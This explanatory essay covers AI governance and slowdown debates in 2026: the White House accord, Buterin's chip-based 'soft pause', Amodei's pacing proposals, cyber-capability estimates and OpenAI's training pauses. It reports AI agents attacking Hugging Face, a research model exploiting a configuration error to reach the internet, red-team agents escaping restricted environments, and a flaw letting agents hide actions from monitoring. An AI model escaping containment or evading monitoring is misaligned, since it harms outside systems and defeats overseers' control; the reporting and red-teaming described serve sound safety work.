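Both sides had a reasonable claim. American voters elected the president, not Amodei, so it would be troubling if a supplier could decide how the army fights. But Anthropic was only declining to help, and wasn't preventing the government from using other tools. The government also went well beyond finding another supplier, and a company that expects such punishment may not refuse next time.

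A company's refusal is a weak safeguard because the government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five companies could each provide the AI for a harmful surveillance program, and each has an independent 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. The government would have about a 58 percent chance of finding a supplier. A law against such surveillance would apply whichever company supplied the AI, and courts could enforce it against the government. The legislation Amodei proposes is therefore a better safeguard than companies' contracts, including his own company's.

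### An accord with auditors but no penalties

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

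Outside auditors could provide the information needed to hold companies accountable. An auditor might find, for example, that a model often attacks systems outside its assigned task. Under the accord alone, the company could release the model anyway. It might hesitate if the findings became public, or if it feared that the government would use other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

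Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. That official might press a company to act on a bad audit, but would answer to a president who has vowed never to "stifle" AI. People outside the United States have even less influence. Neither a European cybersecurity agency nor an Indian hospital signed the accord, and neither can use it to make a company fix a problem that the company's auditor finds.

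The accord would do more if someone other than the company chose the auditor, the main findings were public, and a regulator had to act on serious failures. It could also let foreign governments submit evidence and see the response. A failed audit could then delay a model's release, as a failed safety inspection can ground an airliner.

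## Whether defense can catch up without slowing AI development

People building defenses against AI may need AI development to slow down so that they have enough time. Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling objection to his first d/acc essay came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that the world could build all his defenses if strong AI were half a century away. But they thought AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that six years was too short to build the defenses at the ordinary pace, so people would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin admitted that his first essay had proposed no specific way to do that.

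If builders install good air filters in a tenth of the world's buildings each year and superintelligence arrives in six years, 60 percent of buildings will have them by then. A two-year delay raises that to 80 percent, and builders reach every building only if they also work twice as fast during the delay. Buterin expects people to speed up in an emergency, and thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. His argument for a delay depends heavily on this hopeful guess about politics.

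The objection applies just as much to the entente and the cyber defense programs. A coalition that gets superintelligence in a few years may have to rely on it for defense before anyone knows how to control it. Cyber defenders already have a backlog of reported flaws that would take years to clear.

### A pause built into the chips

Buterin would start with liability. If he were convinced the world needed something stronger, he would want a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

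Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into all industrial AI hardware. To keep running, the hardware would need three new digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If an AI system began acting in ways that risked a catastrophe, one body could withhold its signature, and the machines would stop when the previous week's signatures expired. Consumer devices would keep working, which is one reason Buterin doesn't aim for a 100 percent cut in computing power.

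The signatures wouldn't be tied to particular machines, so the bodies could only authorize all the machines or none. Inspectors would check hardware at random to make sure nobody had removed the chip.

Governments would have to require the chip long before they needed the pause, because existing hardware doesn't have it. Suppose the world's computing power quadruples every year, all new industrial hardware has the chip, and the old hardware stays in use. The old hardware would still provide 10 percent of the total after about 20 months, and 1 percent after about 40. If AGI is three years away, a government that waits a year to pass the rule might be able to cut computing power by 90 percent in time, but not by 99 percent.

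Giving three bodies the power to shut down the world's data centers creates a central authority, which Buterin usually distrusts. He makes it less dangerous by giving the bodies only that one crude power. They can't stop one country's machines and leave another's running, and a military would have difficulty exempting itself. Buterin prefers limiting everyone equally to Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States gets far ahead and then essentially forces China to limit its computers.

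But each body could shut down the industry by mistake, or threaten to do so to get something it wants. If each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 14 percent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to less than 1 percent, but a justified pause would then need two bodies to refuse to sign.

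A soft pause would also stop much of the AI that defenders use to design vaccines and repair software. Defenders would gain a year or two but have far less computing power, a serious drawback for any strategy that relies on AI to build defenses quickly. Buterin himself calls the pause a stopgap, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years anything a supercomputer can do now.

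### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In 2024 Amodei advised democracies to scale up AI quickly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

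His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would require government support for legal reasons.
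3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he doesn't propose to stop training them. He thinks the extra time could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares doing that research on such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

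He still supports the rest of the entente strategy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict chip sales to China, prevent the theft of models and stop unauthorized distillation, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States and its allies. The coalition would, in effect, use part of its lead to slow down.

That lead is probably too short for the delay he wants. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept going at full speed, a one-year delay would use up even a 12-month lead. Two years at half speed would use up as much of the lead as stopping for one year. Less of the lead would be lost if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American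 models, since they would slow down too. Otherwise, a two-year delay requires either much tighter chip controls or an agreement with China.

### What a year is worth in cyber defense

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI's progress in hacking by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is about 2.6 doublings a year, or roughly a sixfold increase. At that rate, if attackers' best model can do a one-hour task today, their best model in a year will be able to do a six-hour task. If AI development were delayed by a year, defenders would face the one-hour model for another year.

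Other estimates of the doubling time imply different annual increases. Three months earlier, AISI itself had estimated eight months, which implies a less than threefold increase per year. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That implies an increase of a little more than fourfold per year.

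All these figures may now be too low. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after AISI's February estimate and substantially exceeded both of its trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, the increase over a year would be sixteenfold.

The estimate also depends on the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that it applies to tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time using no more than 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's simulated company network used about 29 times that limit. Attackers willing to pay for longer runs may therefore do much more than the trend suggests.

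The bigger problem is that other developers can keep catching up while the leading companies pause. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, so a six-month pause that nobody else joined would soon let attackers download models about as good as the ones defenders were using. Defenders would still benefit because stronger models would arrive later. A pause that covers everyone, like Buterin's, avoids this trade-off but is much harder to arrange.

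### Pauses measured in weeks

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents misbehaved. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

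OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses they had used. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. Even a short pause can evidently help defenders outside an AI company if the company uses the time well.

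It didn't settle whether OpenAI's own systems were secure. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

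Anthropic's delay was longer. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He called this a precaution, not a response to a particular incident, and said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued and that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

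If an AI company pauses pretraining for six weeks, dangerous AI may be delayed by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues and the results can go into the delayed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and estimated a median delay of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low.

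Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, because it slows every round of AI improving AI. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, assuming the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. These estimates are very uncertain, but all are well under a year.

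Companies have a strong reason to keep voluntary pauses short. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, sees that clause as a sign of the larger problem that every company might prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down first.

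### Who refuses to slow down and who wants to stop

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States won't be "putting on brakes" and that people want to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". This is a reasonable objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but it is less persuasive against a short one, since a country with a large lead could slow down briefly without falling behind.

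Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would keep the capabilities from attackers for a while, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

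Chinese state media objected for a different reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep China behind while asking it to cooperate. Beijing could more easily accept an equal limit like the one Buterin describes, but that would give up the lead the entente depends on.

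Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. In November he still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far more time than the American lead would allow. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

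On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore comply with a limit based on perplexity alone while its model became much more capable.

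OpenAI relies on agreement between companies and doesn't say who would check that they comply. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Either approach needs inspectors who can see what a company is doing before it announces a model. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.
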